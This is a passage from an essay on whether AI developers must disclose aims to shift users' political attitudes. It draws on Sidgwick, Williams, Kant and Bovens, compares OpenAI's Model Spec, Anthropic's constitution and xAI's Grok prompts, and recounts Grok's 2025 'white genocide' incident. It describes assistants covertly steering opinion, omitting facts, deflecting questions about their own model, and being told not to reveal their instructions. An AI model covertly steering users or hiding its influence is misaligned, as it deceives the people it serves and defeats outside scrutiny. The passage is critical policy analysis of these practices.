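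The invented company could use this reasoning. Suppose its steering makes people less afraid of their neighbours, but only while they don't know about it. Announcing it would then end this benefit, and users would gain only the knowledge that they had lost it. If the steering also prevented some political violence, even people who dislike secrecy might hesitate to insist on an announcement.

Sidgwick's next claim is much harder to accept. If people widely knew that secrecy can make an act right, he argues, they would abuse the idea, so the idea should itself stay fairly secret. He thinks it may even be best for ordinary people to keep rejecting it. A company that followed Sidgwick this far would have a reason to condemn hidden steering in public while practising it. Its public statements about its own aims would be worthless as evidence, and so would those of an honest competitor if outsiders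 could not tell the two companies apart.

Sidgwick was more cautious than this makes him sound. He thought a conscientious person could very rarely be confident of doing no harm. He also pointed out that concealment damages the concealer's habits of honesty, and that social disapproval cannot restrain acts nobody knows about. He wrote that when a group privately relaxes a moral rule for itself, it usually does so for its members' convenience rather than the good of the community. This should worry a developer that regards its own aims as an exception to the rule against hidden influence. The steering would not be rare either, since it would affect every political conversation the assistant has, and rival companies could copy it.

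Piper (1978), in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation*, imagines a strict utilitarian who confides such reasoning to a friend. The friend then has to wonder whether to take any of the utilitarian's advice at face value, since the utilitarian might recommend one thing to bring about another, and even the confession might be a tactic. An assistant's users would face the same uncertainty if they learned that its developer hid aims whenever it thought that was best, and they could not easily confine their doubts to politics.

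### Government House

Bernard Williams's criticism concerns the people who would hide the aim. In *Utilitarianism For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), he asks where in an actual society the people making the utilitarian judgements are supposed to be. If they are in the government, and most of the public does not share their outlook, they resemble colonial administrators who let local customs continue for reasons of their own. Such a government either ignores what the public wants or has encouraged people to want only things that do not conflict with its plans. Williams calls the arrangement "inherently manipulative". *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) named it "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of colonial governors.

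A company that changes political attitudes is at risk of the second fault. Each user who comes to like the other party more becomes less likely to object to a project with that aim. If the company revealed its aim only after five years and then asked users what they thought, the steering might have produced some of their approval. Williams makes a similar point about governments, which cannot simply follow people's preferences because government actions help to form those preferences. So the company needs to disclose its aim before the steering starts, or at least before it has had much effect.

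A company has much less power over its users than a colonial governor had over his subjects, because users can switch to another assistant. This may make the comparison with colonial rule seem unfair, but users cannot leave because of an aim they do not know about.

Luban argues that even if most people judge badly, keeping an aim secret from them makes sense only if the people in charge judge better, and that depends on how they came to be in charge. AI companies choose staff mainly for their ability to build and sell models. It would be a coincidence if they also had unusually good judgement about how warmly citizens should feel towards a political party.

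Philosophers still disagree about Sidgwick's underlying idea. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer side with him, while Hooker, in *Publicity in morality*, defends the requirement that moral rules be suitable for public acceptance. Sidgwick's argument makes it hard to hold premise 2 without exception, since a brief secret that prevented a massacre would probably be justified. It is much less persuasive as a defence of a company's standing policy, which outsiders would never have the chance to correct.

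### Aims that depend on silence

A teacher who lets each of two quarrelling pupils overhear her praising the other would probably fail if she announced what she was doing. A raid on the mafia would achieve little if the police published its date in advance. If harmless or admirable plans can fail when people know about them, it is unclear why such a failure should be a sign of injustice. Kant gave no real argument that it is. He compared his principle to an axiom, which is certain but cannot be proved.

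Luban suggests that a policy's failure once it is made public matters only if whatever causes the failure has some moral justification. Gangsters who hear about a raid and hide have no such justification, so on this view the raid's failure is not a sign of injustice. Suppose instead that courts secretly aimed at social peace but let people believe they aimed at justice, because people then accepted their rulings more readily. Litigants who learned the truth would have a good reason to stop trusting the courts.

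Suppose the invented company announces its aim, and users' ratings of the other party stop rising. Some users may be discounting the assistant's answers because they know the company selects them for their effect. That is sensible, and it counts against the policy. Others may wrongly believe that the company works for the other party, or may have become self-conscious, as people do when someone tells them to relax. These last two reactions are weak evidence about whether the policy was just. The company could find out which reactions are common by telling a group of volunteers about the aim and asking how it affected them.

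The aim might also be achievable without secrecy. In the experiment by Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, participants knew they were there to learn how the other side thinks, and they still became warmer towards it. But learning about people is a different task from agreeing to like them more.

The teacher and the police are not counterexamples to the numbered argument either. Everyone knows that teachers try to settle quarrels and that the police carry out raids, so people can object to these practices without advance notice of each instance. Similarly, Sidgwick thought a utilitarian might approve of lying about how one voted in a secret ballot. It would do no damage if everyone knew that people told such lies, because distrust of what people say about their votes only helps to keep the ballot secret. People need to know about the policy. Whether users should also be able to see each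 act of steering as it happens is a separate question.

### Power that does not need to hide

Kant noticed that a ruler with irresistible power can openly threaten to execute the leaders of any rebellion, and that making the threat public does not weaken it. He concluded that someone with decidedly superior power has no need to conceal his plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, as a result, the stronger a despot becomes, the more of his policies can pass Kant's publicity test.

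Two developers might both train their assistants to favour the same political party. One has a dozen close rivals and loses most of its users the week it announces the aim. The other supplies the assistant on nearly every school and office computer in the country, and hardly anyone leaves. The announcement defeats only the small developer's policy, although the large developer can do far more harm with it. An ideal public would presumably condemn both, but its verdict would then depend on what fair-minded people could accept, not on whether the announcement defeated the policy.

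This objection is decisive against treating the test as sufficient, which Kant never did. The argument that passing the test is necessary still stands, but the objection affects how we should understand premise 2. People who read the large developer's announcement and can do nothing about it know the aim but have little opportunity to object. The announcement still helps them somewhat, because it gives legislators and journalists a stated aim to attack.

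### One policy under three descriptions

Any policy has many true descriptions, and it may pass the publicity test under one and fail under another. Luban observed that the more specific the description, the more likely publicity is to defeat the policy. Even Sidgwick's doctrine of secrecy might pass if described as a willingness to use whatever means serve the utilitarian ideal. Some freedom of information laws contain a public rule that lets authorities refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists. A developer could likewise safely announce that its assistants "may pursue social aims that we do not name", but nobody would learn enough from the announcement to object.

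Suppose the invented company's assistant lowers hostility partly by leaving out facts, such as a politician's remark that his opponents are traitors. The company might announce that its aim is to "promote understanding", and few people would object. But the phrase fits an assistant that reports the remark and explains the anger behind it just as well as one that leaves the remark out. The statement therefore fails Rawls's condition that people be able to tell what a principle requires. It is also misleading, because a user who never hears about the remark understands the debate less well.

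"Reduce hostility to the other party" is far more informative. The woman whose brother faces deportation can now object to having this done to her, and outsiders know which ratings to check to see whether it is working. Announcing the aim might weaken the effect but would not necessarily destroy it, and the company could defend the aim to a great many people. The description still leaves out the method. A user might approve because she assumes that the assistant will explain the other side's reasons, which is only part of what the company is doing.

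The aim, fully described, is to "reduce hostility by omitting inflammatory facts", and the omissions would stop working if that description were published. Users who knew about them would look for the missing remarks elsewhere and distrust every calm summary of a debate, including the accurate ones. They would be right to do so, because they had asked what happened. On Luban's view, their justified reaction makes the failure a sign of injustice. It is also hard to imagine a company willing to defend the practice in public, as Thaler and Sunstein require.

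The company could openly adopt a similar-sounding policy of leaving insults out of short summaries, telling users that it does so, and supplying the insults to anyone who asks. This policy could survive being stated publicly because the company would have changed its conduct as well as its wording.

Kant did not explain how to choose among true descriptions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that his test therefore leaves largely undefined which policies are unjust. One possible answer follows from the numbered argument. If disclosure matters because it lets people object, the description has to include any detail that would give reasonable people a new reason to object. A description of a police raid can leave out the date, because the date gives law-abiding citizens no such reason. But omitting relevant facts gives users a strong reason to object, so the company would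 have to disclose the omissions. Since they could not survive disclosure, it would have to stop making them. It could still try to reduce hostility by other means.

People will disagree about which objections are reasonable, so this rule will not settle every case. But it does prevent a company from choosing the vaguest true description.

A company that trains its model with rewards may not know how the model reduces hostility. Its managers could announce that they want to reduce hostility and sincerely believe that the model does this by explaining each side's reasons, but it may instead have learned to leave out insults without anyone deciding that it should. The managers could truthfully say only that they reward higher ratings and have not found out how the model achieves them. Users could reasonably object to that too, so the company would need to study its model's answers before it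 could make an adequate disclosure.

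## What published specifications promise about influence

A developer can also promise to have no civic objective. OpenAI comes close in its Model Spec, the specification for the GPT models behind ChatGPT, where it pledges that its assistant will not steer users in pursuit of an agenda. Anyone who believes this pledge will assume that OpenAI has no civic objective to disclose, so the pledge's exact scope matters.

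### The no-agenda pledge

The 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) states, under the heading "Don't have an agenda", that the assistant "must never" try to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", whether openly or indirectly. OpenAI's examples of steering are psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, selectively stressing or omitting viewpoints, and refusing to engage with controversial topics.

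This list is broad. If the invented company's assistant leaves the politician's remark about traitors out of its account of the immigration debate, it is concealing a relevant fact. If it mentions the remark but dwells on the sympathetic reasons for that politician's vote, OpenAI could call the answer selective emphasis even if every sentence is true. The pledge also makes no exception for steering that users know about, so an assistant that announced its own agenda at the start of every conversation would still break it.

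OpenAI says it wants the assistant to support users' explorations without trying to influence or constrain their conclusions, because it considers forming opinions a core part of human autonomy and personal identity.

The blogger thezvi recorded in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that the first version, from May 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". That default concerned the assistant's effect on the user, whereas the later pledge concerns whose agenda the assistant serves. The change makes sense for people who want to hear the other side. In the 2025 version, if a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", the assistant should argue for taxes, and OpenAI marks the reply "I'm not here to convince you!" as a violation. But once the assistant may persuade on request, it matters a great deal whose requests count.

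OpenAI ranks its rules, and the instructions the model receives, at five levels:

- Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation.
- Only OpenAI can set or change system rules.
- Deployers, whom OpenAI calls developers, can override rules at the next level.
- Users and deployers can both override user-level rules, but they have to do so explicitly.
- Context alone can override a guideline, as when a request to talk like a realistic pirate implies permission to swear.

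The pledge's "must never" suggests a root rule, but the wording alone does not settle its rank. The next principle, to assume an objective point of view, is only a user-level rule. Under it, the assistant should describe significant views fairly, present the strongest arguments for each, and give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it.

OpenAI's remark that the goal of an AI assistant is "to assist humanity, not to shape it" appears in its commentary on this principle of objectivity, not in the pledge. There, OpenAI explains why the assistant may stay neutral on questions where some people think neutrality is wrong, and adds that users and deployers may customise it to match the viewpoints they prefer. The remark therefore explains a default that they can change. It also makes more sense as a statement about aims than about effects, since even GPT-4o's default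 history summaries moved readers' opinions slightly in the experiment by Shu and colleagues.

### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), an article from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, counts it as the eighth since May 2024 and compares it with the previous one, from August. OpenAI has reorganised the document around five values: being faithful to human intent, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, facilitating human agency, and acting with care. "Seek the truth together", which contained the pledge in 2025, is no longer a chapter.

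It is unclear whether OpenAI kept, moved, reworded or dropped the pledge. The Japanese article, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) all describe what OpenAI added and removed, but none mentions the pledge.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, finds that the ranking of instructions is fundamentally unchanged, as are the red-line principles, a short list of commitments that OpenAI treats as fixed. Objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults. Users and deployers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but Newsroom America reports that the model should not infer such a wish from what it thinks people want to hear.

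OpenAI illustrates this with a user who once said "I'm a committed Democrat" and later asks about a Supreme Court decision that limits judges' deference to government agencies. In the good answer, the model explains that supporters see the decision as a check on agency power and that critics expect weaker regulation and more lawsuits. In the bad answer, the model says that the court's conservative majority has made it much harder for agencies to do their jobs. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, OpenAI wants users never to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation.

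This example is about flattery. A civic objective like the invented company's would instead lead a developer to tell users what they would rather not hear. It also requires no personalisation, since the company could give every user the same softened account of the debate. That account would still conflict with the general default of objectivity, but not with the new rule about personalisation.

The new text on human agency comes closer to the old pledge. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants, or what future society should choose". OpenAI says that replacing people's judgement with the model's own risks "paternalism or worse". The model may still suggest that a user reconsider sending an angry email that she might regret by her own standards, but it may not treat its guess about what she would decide as her decision. OpenAI also tells the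 model not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture, as 日本時事新聞 reports. These passages would rule out much clumsy political steering. Like the pledge, though, the warning concerns a model acting on its own judgement, and it leaves open what happens when a company supplies that judgement.

### Whose agenda counts

Suppose OpenAI adopted the invented company's aim and trained its assistant to make users less hostile to the other party. The assistant might not then have an agenda "of its own". On a narrow reading, the pledge forbids only goals that the model acquired without anyone giving them to it, and this agenda would be OpenAI's. On a wide reading, the pledge forbids any agenda that the user has not set, including this one.

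The phrases "of its own" and "independent agenda" in OpenAI's passage both favour the narrow reading. OpenAI also explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. It says that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality "at a very broad level".

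That explanation also counts against civic objectives, since a company that decides how warmly citizens should feel towards a political party is making a broad moral judgement. But OpenAI is discussing which instructions a model obeys. The invented company's assistant would obey all its users' instructions and change only how it described people.

Other evidence favours the wide reading. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the announcement of the February 2025 version, encouraged thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda", wording that covers anyone's agenda. The list of steering methods also includes refusing to engage with controversial topics. One of OpenAI's examples of a violation is an assistant that won't discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. It is far more likely that a company trained or instructed the assistant to avoid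 the subject than that the assistant developed such an agenda itself. If that refusal counts as steering, companies' agendas must sometimes count too.

Most users would surely read the pledge broadly. Someone who sees "don't have an agenda" in a company's rules for its product would not expect the company to reserve the right to add one. A company that relied on the narrow reading to justify a secret civic objective might comply with the pledge's wording, but it would still mislead its users. OpenAI could remove the doubt by forbidding any political or social agenda that the user has not requested, but it would then have to change what it allows deployers to do.

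### What a deployer can do unseen

OpenAI's specification allows a deployer to have the assistant take one side of a political question. If a user asks "Do you believe in affirmative action?" and no other instructions apply, the assistant can reply that it has no opinion, or that the subject is complex, and then set out what proponents and critics think. If the deployer has told the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, the compliant answer to the same question is "No", followed by an argument that the policy fights discrimination by discriminating. A neutral reply would then violate the specification because it disregards the deployer's instruction.

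OpenAI acknowledges that the user in this example may not know the deployer has overridden the default. It generally allows such customisation, but says some forms of intentional deception break its usage policies and can lead to action against the deployer's account.

A debating club could use this freedom harmlessly because its members know the assistant is playing a part. But if a school district built a homework assistant on OpenAI's model and instructed it to describe one party's voters sympathetically whenever politics came up, the pupils would have no reason to suspect an agenda. OpenAI's no-agenda pledge might even reassure any who had heard of it.

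The rule against lying offers less protection here than it seems to. By default, the assistant must not mislead people by saying false things or deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. OpenAI also forbids it to pursue goals covertly without "disclosure and consent at the relevant authority level". But a deployer can be the relevant authority, so the school district may be able to consent without the pupils knowing. The rule against lying also ranks at user level, and explicit instructions to the contrary override it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a deployer tells a bot called Fred to deflect questions about whether it runs on GPT-4, and the compliant bot answers, "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred."

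OpenAI's red-line principles apply to every deployment, and one of them might stop the school district. OpenAI says it will not allow anyone to use its models to manipulate people, undermine their autonomy or erode "participation in civic processes". How much this forbids depends on what manipulation is. If it is hidden influence, as Susser and colleagues argue, the school district is manipulating its pupils on a large scale. The deployer in the affirmative action example, whose conduct OpenAI permits, may be doing the same. If manipulation means inducing mistakes, as Noggle argues, a deployer who has the assistant give true and relevant reasons does not cross a red line, though one who has it leave out the insult may.

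OpenAI gives two reasons for trusting deployers. It expects those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users to lose out in an open market, and it notes that people can always use its own products for a more transparent experience. The market argument works for restrictions that users notice. If a homework assistant refuses to discuss history, families will complain or switch. But they cannot complain or switch over a political instruction they have never seen, and pupils whose school has chosen the assistant may have no real option to switch anyway.

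The October 2026 revision does not appear to close this gap, since deployers can still explicitly ask for a particular perspective and OpenAI treats the text of their instructions as private by default.

### ChatGPT and the training behind it

OpenAI promises more about the products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. In the 2025 version, it commits to giving people "transparency into the important rules and reasons" behind its models' behaviour, mainly through the Model Spec. It promises further transparency when it adapts that behaviour in significant ways, for example through system messages or to comply with local laws. It also says that customisation should never override any principle ranked above a guideline, which includes the principle of objectivity. OpenAI encourages but does not require deployers to follow these additional commitments.

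In its 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI also describes a commitment not to use its own system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its consumer products. System messages are standing instructions that OpenAI can insert into a conversation. If OpenAI keeps this commitment, it will not use them to steer ChatGPT users toward a particular political party.

However, a developer can also pursue a civic objective through fine-tuning or rewards, which the promise does not cover and which leave no political wording in the prompt.

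OpenAI does make promises about training, but they are less specific. It says it trains its models to follow the Model Spec and, under the heading "No other objectives", commits to optimising them for users' benefit and not for revenue. Clubic reports an example from the latest version, in which the model must not push a paid subscription on a free user who says she is short of money and needs only coding tips and help with emails.

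A civic objective need not bring in revenue, so a rule against pursuing revenue would not exclude it. "Users' benefit" does not clearly exclude it either. The managers of the invented company believe that people live better when they don't hate half the country, so they could sincerely describe warmth towards the other party as a benefit. The woman whose brother faces deportation would disagree, but the phrase doesn't specify whose idea of benefit the training should follow.

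The most useful promise about training may be OpenAI's more general statement that the public version of the Model Spec is fully consistent with the behaviour the company intends. OpenAI admits that this version "may not include every detail", and it repeated both points in 2026. If the statement is true, any unpublished details do not contradict the public version. Secretly training the model to leave out politicians' insults would contradict the published principle of objectivity, so it would break OpenAI's promise even if nobody found out.

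A company could still train its model towards some civic objectives that its specification never mentions. A debate usually has many fair summaries, so the company could generate ten that all meet the standard of objectivity and train the model towards whichever leaves readers feeling warmest. Each answer would comply with the specification, but together they would serve the unstated aim. In 2026, OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style and said it had deliberately left many details of style and personality to users' preferences. That gives users more control, but it also leaves more choices that an unstated training aim could influence.

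By its own standard, OpenAI should publish any civic objective it has, because it wants the Model Spec to list its high-level policies, and an aim to change people's political feelings would plainly be one. OpenAI has a good reason to leave some details out of the Spec, since a policy that tells the model which chemical procedures it must not reveal may have to describe them. That reason does not apply to a civic objective, because stating that the company wants its users to be less hostile would not reveal dangerous information.

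Apart from any gaps in what a specification promises, models may not follow what it does say. OpenAI concedes in both the 2025 and 2026 versions of its specification that its models do not yet fully reflect it, and *SpecEval* (2025), which audited models against their own developers' published rules, found significant gaps between the rules and the models' behavior.

### Whether having no agenda is an agenda

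Even a developer that kept the pledge perfectly would have to make political choices. The day after OpenAI announced the February 2025 version, law professor Eugene Volokh wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Should Empower People to Explore, Debate, and Create Without Arbitrary Restrictions* (2025) that the document was "certainly not entirely viewpoint-neutral". His examples included the rules against praising violent extremist agendas and against hateful content about protected groups. Both rules treat some viewpoints worse than others, though many people would support them.

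OpenAI says openly that on most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it wants the assistant to describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But it wants the assistant to state clearly that fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong.

Less extreme cases are more revealing. Volokh also quotes one in which a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. OpenAI approves of the answer "Absolutely!", followed by warm words about freedom and family. It rejects an answer that dwells on the work still to be done for marginalised communities, on the grounds that this implies there is a correct way to celebrate. The choice is sensible because the user was asking for reassurance, but someone who regards the holiday as a celebration of conquest would not consider the approved answer neutral.

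OpenAI writes that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is "itself a form of agenda" because it implicitly endorses the status quo narrative. An assistant that balances views partly by how widely people accept them also helps established opinions stay established. In 1850, a summary of the women's suffrage debate that followed this rule would have given suffragists very little space. OpenAI also tells the assistant to weigh evidence, which helps with factual disputes but much less with disagreements about values.

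Even if every way of answering favours someone, not every developer has a civic objective to disclose. A developer with a civic objective fails if its users do not change, but OpenAI would have no reason to count it as a failure if people read its assistant's balanced account of wealth taxes and kept their opinions. Similarly, under its rule against hateful content, the assistant refuses to write a slur but need not reform the person who asked for it. Even when a theory has no evidence behind it, OpenAI says that the assistant can explain this but should not try to persuade the user.

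A stronger argument is that the value the pledge protects is itself contested. OpenAI wants people to reach their own conclusions, while some religious and political traditions hold that people do better to accept the guidance of a community or an authority. An assistant that leaves every conclusion to the individual takes a side in that disagreement. But that doesn't mean OpenAI wants to convert anyone. A devout user can ask what her church teaches about euthanasia, and the assistant can tell her without urging her to question it.

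OpenAI comes much closer to a civic objective in the principle "Respect real-world ties". Under the 2025 version, the assistant should support the user's connection to the wider world, even if the user sees it as a companion. In one example, a user feels like giving up on people and wonders whether to stop talking to all her friends. The assistant should sympathise and then ask whether she has thought about telling them how she feels. It should not encourage her to turn inward and focus on what she already has with the assistant.

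This is an aim for how users behave socially. The user in the example did not set it, and neither she nor a deployer can switch it off, because it is a root rule. It therefore looks like a small civic objective that OpenAI has disclosed. Most people would approve of it, especially since the obvious alternative for a company selling a chatbot is to profit from lonely users.

The principle also creates a problem for the wide reading of the pledge. If the assistant may pursue no agenda except the user's, it should not press a lonely person to keep in touch with friends she wants to drop. OpenAI has to read the pledge narrowly or treat the aim of encouraging human contact as an exception. The 2026 version may ease the tension, because an assistant that pursues only goals its users already have is not steering them. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now asks the model to encourage contact with other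 people to the extent that this fits the user's own goals. If someone wants to learn a skill but asks the model to do the work for her, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let her choose.

### Anthropic's stated aims

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has taken a different approach in its model specification, which it calls a constitution. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes the constitution as a written set of principles that guides the model and makes the values behind it more transparent. In the version it published in 2026, Anthropic openly states aims beyond the user's task. It wants Claude to help people think independently and to protect the social institutions through which they govern themselves and settle disagreements.

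Some of this restricts Claude's own conduct. A model that refuses to help rig an election protects an institution without trying to change anyone's attitudes. But a developer that wants people to think more independently has an aim for its users. If years of use made them more dependent on Claude's opinions, Anthropic would have failed by its own standard, even if every answer had been accurate. That part of the constitution fits the definition of a civic objective, although it concerns how people reach their views rather than what they conclude.

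thezvi contrasts the two companies' methods, describing the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action and the constitution as placing its emphasis on character and virtue. He thinks the contrast may have widened with the 2026 revision, in which OpenAI dropped sections that told its assistant to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI called these style guidance, a label he rejects. The difference affects what each company can promise. OpenAI can say that its model has no social goals except those that someone with the right authority has given it. Anthropic cannot easily say this about a model that it wants to have good values, but it can tell people what it hopes those values are.

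The constitution also contains a test for influence. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, it should suspect that something has gone wrong. This resembles the publicity tests that Kant and Rawls inspired, but it applies to what a model says in a conversation rather than to a company's policy on civic aims.

Suppose Claude had been told to reduce hostility and was about to omit the politician's remark about traitors. It could ask whether it would be comfortable adding, "I left out an insult because I want you to think better of his party." An honest assistant presumably would not be, since the user had asked how the debate went. But it could comfortably say, "I have included the reasons his supporters give, because you asked about both sides." The test distinguishes the two answers fairly well, which a plain rule against having an agenda might not.

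Asking whether a model would be comfortable disclosing its influence has at least three weaknesses as a test. First, a model can apply the test only to influence it recognises. If a model had learned from rewards to leave out insults, without representing this as a strategy, it would find nothing to be uncomfortable about. Second, training shapes what a model is comfortable with. If a company taught its assistant that civic peace matters more than a full account of a debate, the assistant could end up comfortable disclosing the omission. Third, the test is hypothetical, so Claude can pass it without telling the user anything.

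Publishing the aims addresses part of the last problem. A user who dislikes a company cultivating her independence of mind can learn that Anthropic aims to do this, then argue with the company or use another product. That meets the main demand of the argument for disclosure, but only for people who know the constitution exists.

Another difficulty is that the aims are broad. Few people object to "independent thinking" until they see how a company pursues it. An assistant might pursue it by giving a user sources for both sides of the immigration debate. It might also suggest, unasked, that the woman whose brother faces deportation examine her hostility to the party responsible. She could welcome the sources but resent the suggestion. To know whether to object, she would need to see both the aim and examples of what Anthropic does and does not want Claude to do in political conversations.

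OpenAI's 2026 value of human agency, which covers strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, is open to the same complaint. It is close to what Anthropic wants, so the two companies' aims for their users may now be more alike than their documents suggest.

### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have made narrower statements. In 2025, Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app dealt mainly with harmful outputs that Gemini should avoid. When Meta released its Llama 4 models that April, it said it wanted them to understand and explain both sides of contentious issues. Meta made this promise of balance in a product announcement, not a full specification. xAI began publishing the system prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after Grok had raised claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A published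 prompt shows the exact instructions the model receives, which a policy document usually doesn't, but it need not explain them.

*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish specifications, but that little independent guidance exists on how to write one. Each company therefore decides for itself which subjects to cover. OpenAI has at least asked outsiders about its choices. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people that led the company to adopt some changes.

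Without a common format, a specification that does not mention civic objectives is ambiguous. The developer may have none, or it may have one and regard it as a training detail. This ambiguity would disappear if developers all answered a standard question about whether they train, instruct or select their models to change users' political or social attitudes, and if so, in what direction. A company with no such aim could answer "no". OpenAI's pledge, as it stood in 2025, fell slightly short of a "no" because it included the qualifier "of its own".

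## Published policy, published prompt and notice during the conversation

A company with a civic objective could announce it once on its website or tell users whenever that objective affects an answer. Bovens (2008) drew a similar distinction for governments in *The Ethics of Nudge*. The distinction matters a great deal for assistants because users can see very little of what shapes an answer.

### Announcing a method and recognising an instance

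Bovens compares two ways of getting people to eat better. In one, a school cafeteria puts the healthy food first in the line, because students tend to take what they reach first. In the other, a government inserts pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, too briefly for anyone to notice. Thaler and Sunstein accept the cafeteria and reject the subliminal pictures, even if the government announces that it is using them.

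A government could announce either method, so the announcement can't be what separates the two cases. Bovens uses the term "type interference transparency" for this openness about the kind of influence a government uses. The subliminal pictures lack "token interference transparency", which is people's ability to recognise each instance of the influence when they meet it. Viewers can't see the pictures, whereas a student can see that the carrots come before the cake.

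Bovens thinks it is enough that a watchful person *could* spot each instance, work out the intention behind it and raise the alarm. This protects the minority who never wanted the government to influence their choices. He doesn't ask the school to put up a billboard explaining the order of the food, because these techniques "work best in the dark". But he thinks watchdogs with special equipment would not be enough, because people also want to be able to become watchful themselves. If voters allowed subliminal pictures, the government could use the same method to advertise itself before an election. *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation* adds that, for a nudge to be transparent, people must be able to infer who designed it, what it is for and how it works.

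Suppose again that a user asks the invented company's assistant how the debate on the immigration bill went. If the assistant adds a reason why the other party's supporters voted as they did, the user can see it, and a watchful user may notice that such reasons appear in every political answer. But the summary would not show that the assistant had left out the politician's remark about traitors. Even a user who checked the record of the debate could not tell whether the company wanted the remark left out or the summary was just short. The omission is therefore more like the subliminal pictures than the cafeteria.

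Whether users can resist steering may matter more than whether they can recognise it. De Marco and Douglas separate the two in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, and they seem right to do so. The woman whose brother faces deportation will probably stay angry whatever tone the assistant takes, and she doesn't need notice of the steering for that. But she would need to know about the steering to object to it.

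### The aim on a website

The invented company could publish its aim, publish its system prompt, or show a notice in the conversation. A statement of the aim on its website might read:

> We train our assistant to make people less hostile to supporters of the political party they oppose. We survey samples of users about their feelings towards that party and count the training as a success if those feelings become warmer.

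Someone who reads this statement can object to the company's aim in public or choose another assistant. She can also discount the assistant's answers about politics, but she can't tell from the statement which ones the aim has changed, so she has to distrust an accurate summary as much as a softened one. She can't switch the steering off either. The statement does cover training, which a published prompt does not.

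### The published prompt

Part of the company's published system prompt might read:

> When a question concerns party politics, give the reasons that each party's supporters offer for their position. In short summaries, leave out personal insults between politicians unless the user asks for them.

The published prompt is much more informative about the method. A user who has read it knows what is missing from a summary and how to get it. But the company also rewards the model in training for raising users' ratings of the other party. The prompt doesn't mention warmth, surveys or hostility, and most readers would mistake it for a rule about balance and good manners.

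*Make The Prompt Public*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that companies should publish their prompts because the prompt is the easiest place for an impulsive executive or a rogue employee to slant a model, and publication would let people notice. The group also wants companies to publish their model specifications, because a company with a patient plan to manipulate public opinion could use fine-tuning instead of the prompt.

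### What happened when xAI published Grok's prompts

Grok's problems in 2025 are the best evidence so far of what publishing a prompt achieves. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on Musk's social network, X. xAI later said that the change was unauthorised and "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" (quoted in 404 Media, *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, 2025). For a few hours Grok kept raising the supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when replying to a baseball podcast's question about a player's statistics.

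The public could not read the instruction. Grok produced a version that required it to accept the claim of white genocide as real and bring it up even when the question was unrelated. But *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out that models often make such things up. xAI did not disclose who had made the change, and some people suspected that it was in another tool connected to Grok, not in the prompt.

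xAI then promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, it also promised stricter internal review, which whoever made the change had got round, and a team to monitor Grok day and night. xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly suppressed sources critical of Musk.

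In early July, xAI revised the prompt to tell Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. The next sentence, which MS NOW quotes, was "No need to repeat this to the user." Anyone could read both sentences on GitHub, but people who asked Grok about the news got answers based on distrust of the press, and Grok did not have to tell them so. In Bovens's terms, xAI was open about the type of influence but discouraged Grok from revealing the instances.

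The sentence may have been meant only to keep the assistant from tediously reciting its instructions in every reply. xAI told Grok 4, the model it released that week, not to mention its guidelines unless a user explicitly asked, and Willison found that it readily repeated them. Google had been more secretive about Gemini's pictures in 2024. AI Futures Project quotes the instruction used to generate them, which ended by telling the model not to mention or reveal the guidelines.

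Publication did help outsiders explain Grok's behaviour. Grok's reply to one user described electing more Democrats as "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Lucas Hansen, a programmer who co-founded the nonprofit CivAI, traced the tilt to the new prompt. The New York Times later compared Grok's answers under successive prompts, according to The Decoder's summary, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. On 8 July Grok answered that there were potentially infinite genders. On 11 July, after xAI added an instruction not to trust the mainstream media blindly, it answered that there were two. Four days later xAI brought back an earlier prompt. If xAI had kept its prompts secret, readers would have had to guess why the answers changed.

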